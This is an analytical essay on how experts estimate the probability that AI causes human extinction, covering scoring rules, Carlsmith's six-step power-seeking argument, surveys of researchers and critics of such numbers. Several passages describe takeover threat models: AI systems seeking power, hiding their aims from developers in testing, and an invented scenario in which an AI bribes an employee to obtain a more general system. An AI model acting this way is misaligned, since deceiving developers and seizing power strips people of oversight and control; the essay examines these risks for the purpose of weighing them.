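You can measure a credence by the odds at which someone would bet. If you think an event has a 10% chance, you should be willing to pay up to $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if it happens, and to sell the same ticket for anything over $10. Inconsistent credences can lead you to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. If you gave the event 10% and its opposite 80%, you would be willing to sell tickets on both for just over $90 in total, and you would have to pay out $100 whether or not the event happened.

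Bets on extinction don't work because no one would be alive to pay or collect. A ticket that pays $100 if AI kills everyone would be worthless to its buyer, so its price would be close to zero whether traders thought the risk was 1% or 60%.

People have tried to get round this by paying the believer first. The sceptic hands over $100 now, and the believer returns it with something extra if everyone is still alive in ten years. If we ignore ordinary interest, a believer who puts the risk at 10% breaks even by promising about $111, since 0.9 × $111 is about $100. The extra $11 is only about 1.1% a year, and doubts about inflation or whether the believer will repay could easily matter more. At 50% the repayment would be $200, or about 7% a year, so it would be much easier to use this kind of bet to distinguish Soares from a sceptic than to distinguish someone at 10% from a sceptic.

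How people live is also some evidence of what they believe. According to Mint, Soares told The Atlantic's chief executive that he had put nothing into his retirement account for a decade. That suggests he is sincere, but it doesn't make him more likely to be right.

### Numbers and words

Giving a percentage for extinction is clearer than calling it "possible" or "unlikely", because the listener doesn't have to guess how unlikely the speaker thinks it is. Many people think it would be more honest to drop the numbers, but the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, argued against this in a 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He points out that nobody objects when experts say that humans probably won't land on Mars before 2050, although that is a one-off event too. The phrase "very unlikely" fits both a landing on Pluto by 2050,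 which would take extraordinary luck, and a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, which would take new physics.

In March 1951, the office of Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, issued an intelligence estimate which concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The man was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and found that they also disagreed about what it meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%, as he recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

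Wark, another CIA author, reported a similar survey result in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. The survey found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about the other expressions. Warnings about AI often use words whose meaning is disputed in this way. Someone who puts the probability at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both agree with Coxon that AI "could kill us all."

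Kent's remedy was a fixed scale on which "almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "probably not" about 30%, and "almost certainly not" about 7% (give or take five points). A 10% estimate falls in the last band, so an analyst who followed the scale could report a 10% chance of extinction by saying that AI will "almost certainly not" kill everyone. This would be faithful to the number, but hardly anyone would hear it as a warning. Kent saw the danger and reminded his readers that an event "almost certain" not to happen still had an appreciable chance, perhaps 5%, of happening.

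Some of Kent's colleagues resisted the whole idea. He called them "poets", and one of them told him he was giving language a "bogus precision". People now say the same about p(doom). Alexander replies that people who often use probabilities tend to be well calibrated, meaning that things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. For superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on many scored forecasts, even the difference between 20% and 23% is informative. Kent was more cautious, and cut his original eleven grades of likelihood to five because his evidence could not support such fine distinctions. His caution seems the better guide for estimates of extinction, since nobody has a scored record on events of that kind.

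### How far Alexander's defence reaches

You can't tell from a probability how much the speaker knows. Alexander illustrates this with a fair coin and a coin that you suspect is biased, though you don't know which way. You should give heads 50% in both cases, even though you know far more about the fair coin. Similarly, one researcher might reach 10% after a year of work and another after a moment's thought, and you would have to ask them to find out how they reached it.

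This causes confusion outside the labs. According to Axios, a 10% p(doom) inside a lab "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology". People outside the labs hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The odds are the same, but an aircraft engineer would normally base them on test data.

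Alexander's most persuasive example is Samotsvety, a team of forecasters who win contests and sell their forecasts to clients. He argues that when they give a president's impeachment a 17% chance, 17 is better than other numbers in ways that people can check. Events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and an oil company that relied on their figures would do better over the years than one that picked numbers at random. If someone still insists that the figure isn't really a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way.

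That settles the matter for impeachments, because forecasters can answer many questions about politics and check their results. It shows that a number for a one-off event can be good or bad, but not that anyone's number for extinction is good, and skill at short-range political questions may not carry over. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about impeachment, but thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

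He then claims that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. This is the weakest step in the essay, because the answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities. The same person could just as well list three outcomes, in which everyone dies, some people survive under AI rule, or humans stay in charge, and give each a third. But his case doesn't need this step, because, as he says, we do know some relevant things, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

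He also responds to the complaint that people quote probabilities instead of arguing. He writes that saying the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% is like saying that climatologists believe in global warming. You learn that a knowledgeable person has been persuaded, and you can go and read his reasons. Hubinger's figure is likewise a report of what Hubinger believes. But the comparison is too generous, because climatologists broadly agree, whereas people who have worked at frontier labs give estimates from practically zero to 85%.

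### One outcome is a poor test

On the morning of the 2016 US presidential election, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 28.6% chance of winning, according to Chance's *Epic Fail?*. His win didn't show that the forecast was wrong, because an event with a 28.6% probability should happen more than a quarter of the time. A columnist for Quanta Magazine (2016) nevertheless wrote that he had "made a mockery" of the forecasters. Simply Statistics' *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016) compared Trump's chances to those of a baseball team that is three games to two down in the World Series. Such a team has to win twice in a row, which happens one time in four if the sides are evenly matched, and people don't usually conclude from a comeback that the odds were wrong.

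We did learn something from the result about the other forecasters, who had given Trump a chance of between 0.1% and 14%. His victory was twice as likely if FiveThirtyEight's figure was right as if 14% was right, and 286 times as likely as if 0.1% was right. A single outcome can therefore be strong evidence against a near-certain forecast but only weak evidence against a moderate one. Hubinger's 10% is moderate in this sense. If everyone is alive in September 2036, people may say that he was wrong, but they will be making the same mistake.

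### How to score a probability

The usual tool for scoring forecasts is the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 10% claim scores 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if it does.

| Stated probability | Score if the event doesn't happen | Score if it does | Average score if such events happen 10% of the time |
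|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.098 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.090 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 |

The right-hand column shows why forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. If events of some kind happen one time in ten, a forecaster who gives 10% gets the best average score in the long run. But someone who gives 1% does only slightly worse, so it takes many questions to tell the two apart. On a single question, luck can matter more than skill. FiveThirtyEight scored 0.51 on Trump's victory, much worse than the 0.25 for calling the race a toss-up, though better than the 0.74 for giving him a 14% chance.

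Scores for extinction forecasts are biased as well as noisy. People can calculate the scores only if humanity survives, and in that case the lowest probability always scores best. Someone who gave a 0% chance of extinction by 2036 would then get a perfect score, even if humanity had survived only by luck.

Pooling several claims helps only a little when the probabilities are low. If ten independent claims each have a true probability of 10%, the chance that none of them comes true is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave ten such warnings would therefore see nothing happen about a third of the time. It would take 29 claims to bring that chance below 5%.

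For extinction we have only one claim to check, and surviving the period it covers is weak evidence about whether the estimate was right. Suppose you think the risk over a decade is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. The probability of survival is 0.9 under the first view and 0.99 under the second. If the decade passes safely, the weight on the 10% view falls from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.99), or about 48%. If the risk under each view stayed the same in later decades, it would take about 240 years of survival before you favoured the 1% view by ten to one.

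Extinction would be far stronger evidence than survival. It would raise the weight on the 10% view to 91%, but nobody would be alive to observe it.

If you began evenly divided between a 50% and a 1% chance of catastrophe within a decade, a safe decade would cut the weight you give the 50% estimate from a half to about a third. Higher estimates lose more weight when no catastrophe happens, so survival would count against Soares's figure much more than against a figure of 10%, though it wouldn't refute either.

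### Can anything count against the claim?

Heidy Khlaaf objected that nobody can disprove the extinction argument. She told Scripps News that falsifiability keeps scientific claims from resembling religious ones. Axios similarly complained when the news broke that the researchers' warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise".

Khlaaf's objection applies to a warning with no date, because whoever gave it can always say that the disaster is still to come. It doesn't apply to a flat prediction with a deadline, such as "AI will kill everyone by 2036", which will be proved false if people are still alive in 2037. No single outcome can disprove a probability of 10%. The same is true of a 10% chance of rain, but we can test weather forecasters by pooling thousands of days, and we can't do that with human extinction. Hubinger's figure, taken on its own, is therefore as untestable as Khlaaf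 says.

The usual reply is that people who expect a catastrophe also expect things to happen on the way to it, and other people can score those expectations. Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021. According to *AI 2027*, he got many things wrong but foresaw $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports more than a year before ChatGPT came out. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* graded the scenario and reports the impression that his specific technical claims were generally more accurate than his claims about society, and that he underestimated what AI systems would be able to do.

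The *AI 2027* team has also changed its later forecasts in response to events. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", an AI better than the best engineers at a leading AI company, was 2030. By January 2026 it was early 2032, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original numbers. Kokotajlo's median had moved to late 2029, partly because progress had been slightly slower than he expected. These revisions suggest that the forecasters' beliefs respond to evidence.

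Anthropic predicted AGI by early 2027, a claim that should be settled soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects events to clearly falsify it by the middle of that year. It offers a weaker claim, that by early 2027 AI systems will succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled research engineer a full working day. But it also has to ask what probability Anthropic was giving its prediction, since "we expect" sounds like more than 50% and not all of the company's statements sounded so sure.

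This answers Khlaaf only on the early steps, such as how fast AI improves and whether it takes over AI research. Those steps matter a great deal to Hubinger, whose main worry is self-improving AI. If AI research slowed down for years, he would have a strong reason to lower his estimate. But a forecaster could be right about every advance in coding and still be wrong about whether a superintelligent system could kill eight billion people. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon told Scripps News that talk of an unfathomable superintelligence is fine in casual conversation, but that laws need a chain of physical, measurable evidence. Scored forecasts can supply part of that chain, but not yet the last part, where Soares says the details are beside the point.

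It would help if people who give these estimates wrote down what they expect to see by, say, 2029, and how that differs from what someone whose estimate is 1% expects. Any differences would let us learn something before the period the estimate covers is over. If there are none, the two disagree only about the final step to catastrophe, and nothing that happens before it will show who was right.

### When people heed a warning

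Warning people about a risk can also change its probability. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that governments will act on the danger. She puts the risk of extinction over the decade at 2% if they act and 12% if they don't. Her overall estimate is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.1, or 10%. Then governments act, partly because of her warning, and her estimate falls to 2%. The 10% was not a mistake, because she gave it before anyone knew what governments would do.

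People tend to judge warnings by what happened afterwards. After Hurricane Irma hit Florida in 2017, many thought meteorologists had done badly because they had overestimated the threat to some places, according to MPR News' *How did media get election wrong?* (2017). Evacuating a city doesn't change the hurricane, so people can still compare the storm with the forecast. But if a warning about AI stops a company from building a dangerous system, nobody can observe what that system would have done and compare it with the warning.

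Anyone who issues a false alarm can claim that the alarm prevented the disaster. The best protection against this is to state in advance the probability of disaster if people act on the warning, the probability if they don't, and what would count as acting. Paul Christiano did part of this in 2023, when he put the probability of a takeover by human-built systems at 15% with the precautions he expected and about 50% without them. If people take those precautions and no takeover follows, the outcome won't show whether his 50% estimate was right.

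## How the numbers are made, and how far to trust them

Evan Hubinger published no calculation with his estimate of "more than 10%", and most people who give such figures don't publish one either. They could have judged the whole question at once, started from how often similar things have happened, or split the event into steps, given each a probability and multiplied. Many people probably mix these methods. Knowing which method most influenced a figure helps in judging it, because each is prone to different errors.

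### Judging the whole question at once

Someone who estimates the risk directly weighs everything they know and settles on a number that seems right. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists Hubinger's figure beside Geoffrey Irving's 50% and that of Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

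A direct judgement can use knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as a feel for how models behave in training. It also covers every route to disaster, including ones the speaker couldn't list. But nobody else can check it, and it can change a lot without explanation. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, as saying in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. He may have had good reasons to change his mind, but we can't learn them from the two numbers.

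### Starting from similar cases

A reference class is a set of past cases that someone treats as similar enough to a new case to supply a starting frequency. Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids large enough to cause a global catastrophe, though nobody has seen one hit. They extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones they have observed, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide.

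The asteroid example comes from Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that nothing similar is possible for AI. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

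AI could be placed in many reference classes, and they give very different starting frequencies. If AI belongs with other technologies, the frequency is close to zero, because none of them has killed everyone. If it belongs with new species cleverer than existing ones, the record looks worse, since the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the chimpanzee argument suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Chimpanzees also did not steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of how AI develops.

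Counting the deaths AI has already caused doesn't help much. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that a trend line through those deaths would probably give a very low probability of extinction, but would describe today's AI and not the future systems people worry about. Reference classes are still a useful check. Anyone who starts near zero and ends at 10% should be able to say what makes AI so different from earlier technologies.

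### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report, written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to estimate the probability of catastrophe by splitting the event into steps. It covers one route to existential catastrophe by 2070, in which AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended and humanity permanently loses control. He considers systems that could outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people.

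Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true. The last column shows what happens if every factor is a little higher.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Slightly higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 75% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
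| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 50% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 75% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 50% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 98% |
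| **Product of all six** | **about 5%** | | **about 12%** |

Carlsmith gave premise 3 a probability of 40% because he expected developers to catch many problems in testing, unless a system actively deceived them. He also thought it might not be very hard to train away most of the tendency to seek power. He gave premise 5 the same probability because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less severe than everyone being disempowered.

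Few people could say with confidence that their probability for any of these premises is 65% rather than 75%. Yet adding ten points to each of the first five and three to the last more than doubles the final estimate, to about 12%, and subtracting the same amounts lowers it to 1.8%. In Carlsmith's own tests with low and high inputs, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

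In May 2022 he added a note saying that his total was now above 10%. The note gives no new values for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he changed, but a modest rise in each would have been enough.

Carlsmith's revised estimate and Hubinger's are both "more than 10%", but for very different events and periods. Carlsmith estimated the chance that humanity is permanently disempowered by 2070, an outcome that some or even most people might survive. Hubinger's estimate is for everyone dying within ten years.

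The first premise also matters when comparing the 5% with newer estimates. Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that nobody would be able to build such systems by 2070. Someone who is now certain they will be feasible by then, but keeps his other numbers, would get about 8%.

### Whether long chains give low answers

Giving a catastrophe a 5% probability means being about 95% confident that it won't happen. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* made this point to Carlsmith and called it "an awful lot of confidence". Other critics thought that the six-step method itself had lowered his estimate.

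Splitting an estimate into many steps can make the total too low, because people are reluctant to call anything 99% likely. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to about 35%, even if every step is really close to certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the "multiple stage fallacy".

It is also hard to imagine having already learned that the earlier premises are true. In a world that has reached premise 5, AI has done a trillion dollars of damage and people have probably failed to act on earlier warnings. The probability for premise 5 should reflect how much worse that world looks than ours.

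The catastrophe could also happen if one of the premises is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts that his total is a lower bound for this reason, and suggests adding a percentage point or two.

Nate Soares thinks the chain should instead list the many things that must go right for humanity to survive. If survival took five successes, each 80% likely given the ones before, humanity would have about a 33% chance. The numbers in both chains look plausible, but the earlier chain gives a chance of disaster of about 5%, and this one gives about 67%.

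A detailed scenario can also make a catastrophe seem too likely. A story about a particular laboratory and a particular virus is easier to believe than "something goes wrong", although every added detail makes the story less probable. Judging the whole scenario at once can also hide how many things have to happen. Carlsmith had some of this doubt about his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go". He thought such visions of the future generally turn out wrong, often in ways nobody discussed. He also noted that the friends and colleagues he talked to most about the subject were heavily selected for being worried about it.

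Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps made little difference, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah assigned his own probabilities to the steps in the chain before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be about 4%.

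Soares also used roughly three steps, but his values were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. That is some 17 times the result of Carlsmith's short version, so the number of steps can't explain their disagreement. They differ most on the last step, whether power-seeking systems that companies have already deployed would go on to disempower humanity. Carlsmith gave that a 20% probability and Soares 95%. Breaking the estimates into steps doesn't settle who is right, but it shows which step they most need to debate.

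### A shorter chain and some missing branches

In July 2023, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said on the Australian radio programme *Background Briefing* that the chance of AI turning out "catastrophic" was about 20%. He put the chance of AI reaching human-level abilities within a decade at 50%, and the chance that it would then turn against humanity at scale, or that people would use it to do so, at more than 50%. He thought the chance of holding off such attacks was "maybe 50 per cent".

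These multiply to 12.5% if the middle step is exactly 50%, 20% if it is 80%, and 25% if it is 100%. His inputs therefore allow anything from 12.5% to 25%, and "around, like, 20 per cent" is about as precise as they can support. The calculation is short enough to check in one's head, but each step is broad. The middle one combines deliberate misuse by people with AI systems acting on their own, and Carlsmith's report includes only the second.

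A chain also gives too low a total if its author forgets a whole route to disaster. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, offer a way to check for this. They ask whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who did. That gives five categories, each with an invented story:

- Nobody intends it. Robots take over the economy and cover farmland with solar panels, and people starve.
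- States intend it. Automated drone fleets answer small border violations with larger ones until the war is global.
- Institutions intend it. A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen after making a vaccine for its own staff.
- Individuals intend it. Terrorists rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until they have removed every point of failure.
- An AI intends it. A system built to run social media obtains a more general AI by bribing an employee, and the two later dispose of humanity.

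If a scenario fits more than one category, Critch and Tsimerman put it in the first that fits, so the categories don't overlap and their probabilities can be added. Someone who gave 5% to the last category but forgot the other four would reach a total of 9% by giving each of those 1%.

Carlsmith's chain belongs mainly in the last category, though power-seeking systems could also kill people as a side effect. Hubinger's figure should cover all five, if he meant what he wrote. But the taxonomy doesn't show how likely each category is. Questions like "did anyone intend it?" make it easy to cover every possibility, and the vivid stories make their categories feel more probable than they are. The taxonomy also leaves out extinction through falling births, and it counts events that kill *almost* everyone, which Hubinger's wording does not.

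### Hinton's two figures

Even a finished estimate can change when its author considers what other people think. Geoffrey Hinton's own impression of the risk is more than 50%, but his overall estimate is 10–20%. He explained in 2024 that he gives the lower figure because other people think the risk is lower, and that it takes into account "the opinions of everybody I know".

He gave no formula, but the numbers could fit together as a weighted average. If he gave his own 50% a weight of a quarter and other people's average of, say, 5% a weight of three quarters, the result would be about 16%.

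The adjustment is reasonable if the others are about as well informed as he is and have looked at the question separately, but less convincing if they got their opinions from one another. Hubinger, Christiano and Soares all gave Carlsmith input on his report, for example, so agreement among these four would be weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. Averaging many published figures may also count the same opinions several times, because some figures, like Hinton's lower one, already include what other people think.

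*Does AI pose an existential risk?*, from the Australian university QUT, quotes only Hinton's 10–20% figure, which it presents as the chance of extinction within three decades. It omits his own impression, which was several times higher. Both figures are gut feeling, and Hinton has called the lower one "a wild guess".

### The case against giving numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most thorough case against basing policy on these numbers. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to past cases, by calculating from a trusted model of how the world works, or by asking the sceptic to trust their judgement. Extinction by AI has no suitable past cases to compare it with, and no theory of technology and politics is as reliable as the physics of asteroids. That leaves only judgement, and they call the resulting estimates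 "feelings dressed up as numbers". Governments that restrict what people can do owe them an explanation, and an expert's feeling that the risk is 10% is a weak one.

Carlsmith's method falls somewhere between the second and the third. He argues for the structure of the chain, but the probabilities he puts into it are judgements.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record is not enough reason to trust their estimates of very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. To be 95% sure that the first would get the better score, you would need about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with the Brier score.

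This is a serious problem for anyone trying to choose between 1% and one in a million. It matters less for a figure like 10%, because a forecaster who gave 10% to each of a hundred events and saw only one happen would look badly calibrated. But those events would have to be something other than AI catastrophes, and skill at forecasting them may not carry over.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the numbers are probably too high, because people who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high p(doom) can be a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. They deliberately leave out reasons why people might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict AI. But who bears the burden of proof is a political question and has no bearing on how large the risk is. A reader replied under the essay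 that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

Hubinger's post set off a second round of criticism in September 2026. Gold (2026), an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, responded with *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. He thinks that when the public hears "10%" from an alignment scientist, they take it for an expert estimate like those of epidemiologists during the Covid pandemic. But epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology to work from, and nobody has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and thinks people should warn about them without using numbers. He also complains that Hubinger only left college in 2019, which is a weaker point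 because, by Gold's own account, a longer career would not have made anyone an expert on the question.

Bryan Cantrill, who builds computers, is angrier. In The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026), he says that as a student he told a room full of people that a virus was spreading through their machines, then couldn't calm them down when he admitted it was a prank. He thinks technologists are now doing something similar on a much larger scale, and that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He argues that engineering takes physical work as well as intelligence, that robots can't do this work today, and that they seem unlikely to learn it in time. That is a real argument about one step in the chain, and someone could answer it with evidence about robots. But he wrongly attributes the 10% to Jacob Coxon as well as Hubinger, since Coxon's thread gave no probability.

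The American political site Talking Points Memo compared the exchange of figures to a late-night dorm-room argument in which people put probabilities on things they have no framework for. It called extinction "a very real risk", but said people would learn more from smaller disasters they can picture, such as a rogue AI taking over the electrical grid in the Pacific Northwest and locking everyone out.

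Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to ignore the figures, Gold wants people to warn in words rather than numbers, and Talking Points Memo wants them to talk about something else. These critics give good reasons to distrust any particular number, but an unreliable number isn't necessarily too high.

### What can be said for numbers

People who don't give a number still have to judge how likely the risk is. When Gold writes that AI poses serious risks, he must think they are more likely than one in a billion, or the warning would be pointless. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, and that too depends on a rough idea of how likely one is. Carlsmith published his percentages because he thought they would make it easier to disagree usefully than a phrase like "significant risk". They did, because the gap between him and Soares could be traced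 to a particular step, which would have been impossible if both had written "significant".

But people misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered the experts by calling herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Nobody has to give a number, and the mathematician Gowers (2026) was more informative than if he had given one he didn't believe in. He joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new AI safety institute while saying in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he was far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk.

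In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities let people track who has been right about AI progress. That works for forecasts of progress but doesn't directly help people judge forecasts of extinction.

A range can show how unsure someone is. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate can fairly be reported as about 5%, and anywhere from 1% to 40% on inputs he found plausible. Few people would mistake that for a measurement.

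But there is more than one way to turn ranges into a single number. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates treated the probability of each step in such a chain as uncertain and calculated a best estimate of about 1.6%, with the risk more likely than not to be below 3%. A commenter objected that this estimate relied on geometric means, which give very low values much more influence than ordinary averages do, and that the essay was too confident in that choice.

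The choice between an ordinary average and a geometric mean can matter a great deal. If you think there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, the weighted geometric mean is about 1.5%. But your probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%, and most of that comes from the case you think unlikely. The ordinary average is the right one for a single person's uncertainty about a risk, though a geometric mean may be a sensible way to combine several people's opinions.

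### What would count as better evidence

The simplest improvement would be for researchers to show how they got their figures. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want forecasters to stop publishing, but they ask them to explain their process and evidence clearly. Hubinger could list the steps he has in mind, give a probability range for each and say what would change it. Readers could then see whether his "more than 10%" depends mostly on superintelligence arriving soon, on alignment being hard, or on humans being unable to fight back.

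He would also need to say what he expects people to do about the danger. With an asteroid, we can work out the risk if nobody acts, and then how much a deflection mission would reduce it. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway to sell them.

Evidence is most useful on the premises that could change the estimate most. In Carlsmith's chain, becoming certain of premise 6 would raise the total only from 5.1% to 5.4%, while raising either premise 3 or premise 5 from 40% to 80% would double it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) is a useful model because it organises the evidence around claims that closely follow Carlsmith's premises. For premise 3, the best evidence would be tests of whether developers can reliably detect a system that is hiding its aims,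 especially if the result held up as models became more capable. For premise 5, it would help to know how quickly people could regain control after a serious incident and whether they then fixed the cause.

Some of the evidence has to come from fields outside AI. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, breaks risk down into a hazard, what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. Suppose AI helps someone design a virus that kills everyone. Whether such a virus is possible is a question for biologists, and AI researchers have not answered it. A virologist's estimate of how many people could survive an engineered pandemic would be better evidence on this point than another p(doom) from a programmer. Benthall would look to social scientists, and to the supply chains for chips and energy, to find out whether AI systems could dominate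 humanity.

Experiments and computer models can help only if they resemble the real danger in the relevant ways. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) examines the argument that an extremely powerful system pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would wipe out humanity, and identifies the properties a model needs to be useful for evaluating that argument. For example, a simulated world in which the AI has no way to harm anyone would show no extinctions, no matter how dangerous the real system was.

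## How lab researchers' figures compare with surveys and forecasting panels

We can also judge Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" by comparing it with estimates from other people who know about AI. Research groups have surveyed thousands of AI researchers on the question, and one group ran a tournament that brought together AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records. Typical answers in the main studies range from under 1% to about 10%. To compare them with Hubinger's figure, we need to know what event each group had in mind and who chose to answer.

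### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Its lead researcher writes in the group's *FAQ* that it surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, the month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey of AI researchers. The survey team sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%.

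Grace, Stewart and colleagues had asked researchers the same question in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Of the survey's 2,778 participants, 1,321 answered this version, with a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The 2023 mean is sometimes given as 14.4%, but that figure comes from a version of the question with a 100-year deadline, and using it makes the later rise look larger than it was.

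The median doubled between the two surveys, but this may reflect only a small change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so many answer exactly 5% or 10%. If the share giving at least 10% rises from just under half to just over half, the median jumps from 5% to 10%. In 2023 that share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording. In 2024 it was 51% of the 1,489 answers across three versions of the question. About a quarter of those answers were 25% or more.

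The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. Someone who says "AI researchers put the risk at 16%" is citing an average of widely differing answers.

### How the wording changes the answer

The 2023 survey gave different versions of the extinction question to different participants, so we can see how much the wording matters.

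| Version of the question in 2023 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI, no deadline | 19.4% | 10% |

The third event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Yet the median and mean estimates were higher among people who saw the third version. Mentioning a loss of control may have made them think of a route to disaster that the general question didn't specify.

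In a fourth version, participants instead divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only about 9%. People seem to give fewer very high answers when they must also assign probability to good outcomes.

Wording has an even larger effect on dates. In the 2024 survey, the researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave an even chance that it would be possible by 2098. According to Portfolio, the survey team couldn't fully explain the 56-year gap. Differences of a few percentage points between surveys of extinction risk therefore mean very little unless the questions match.

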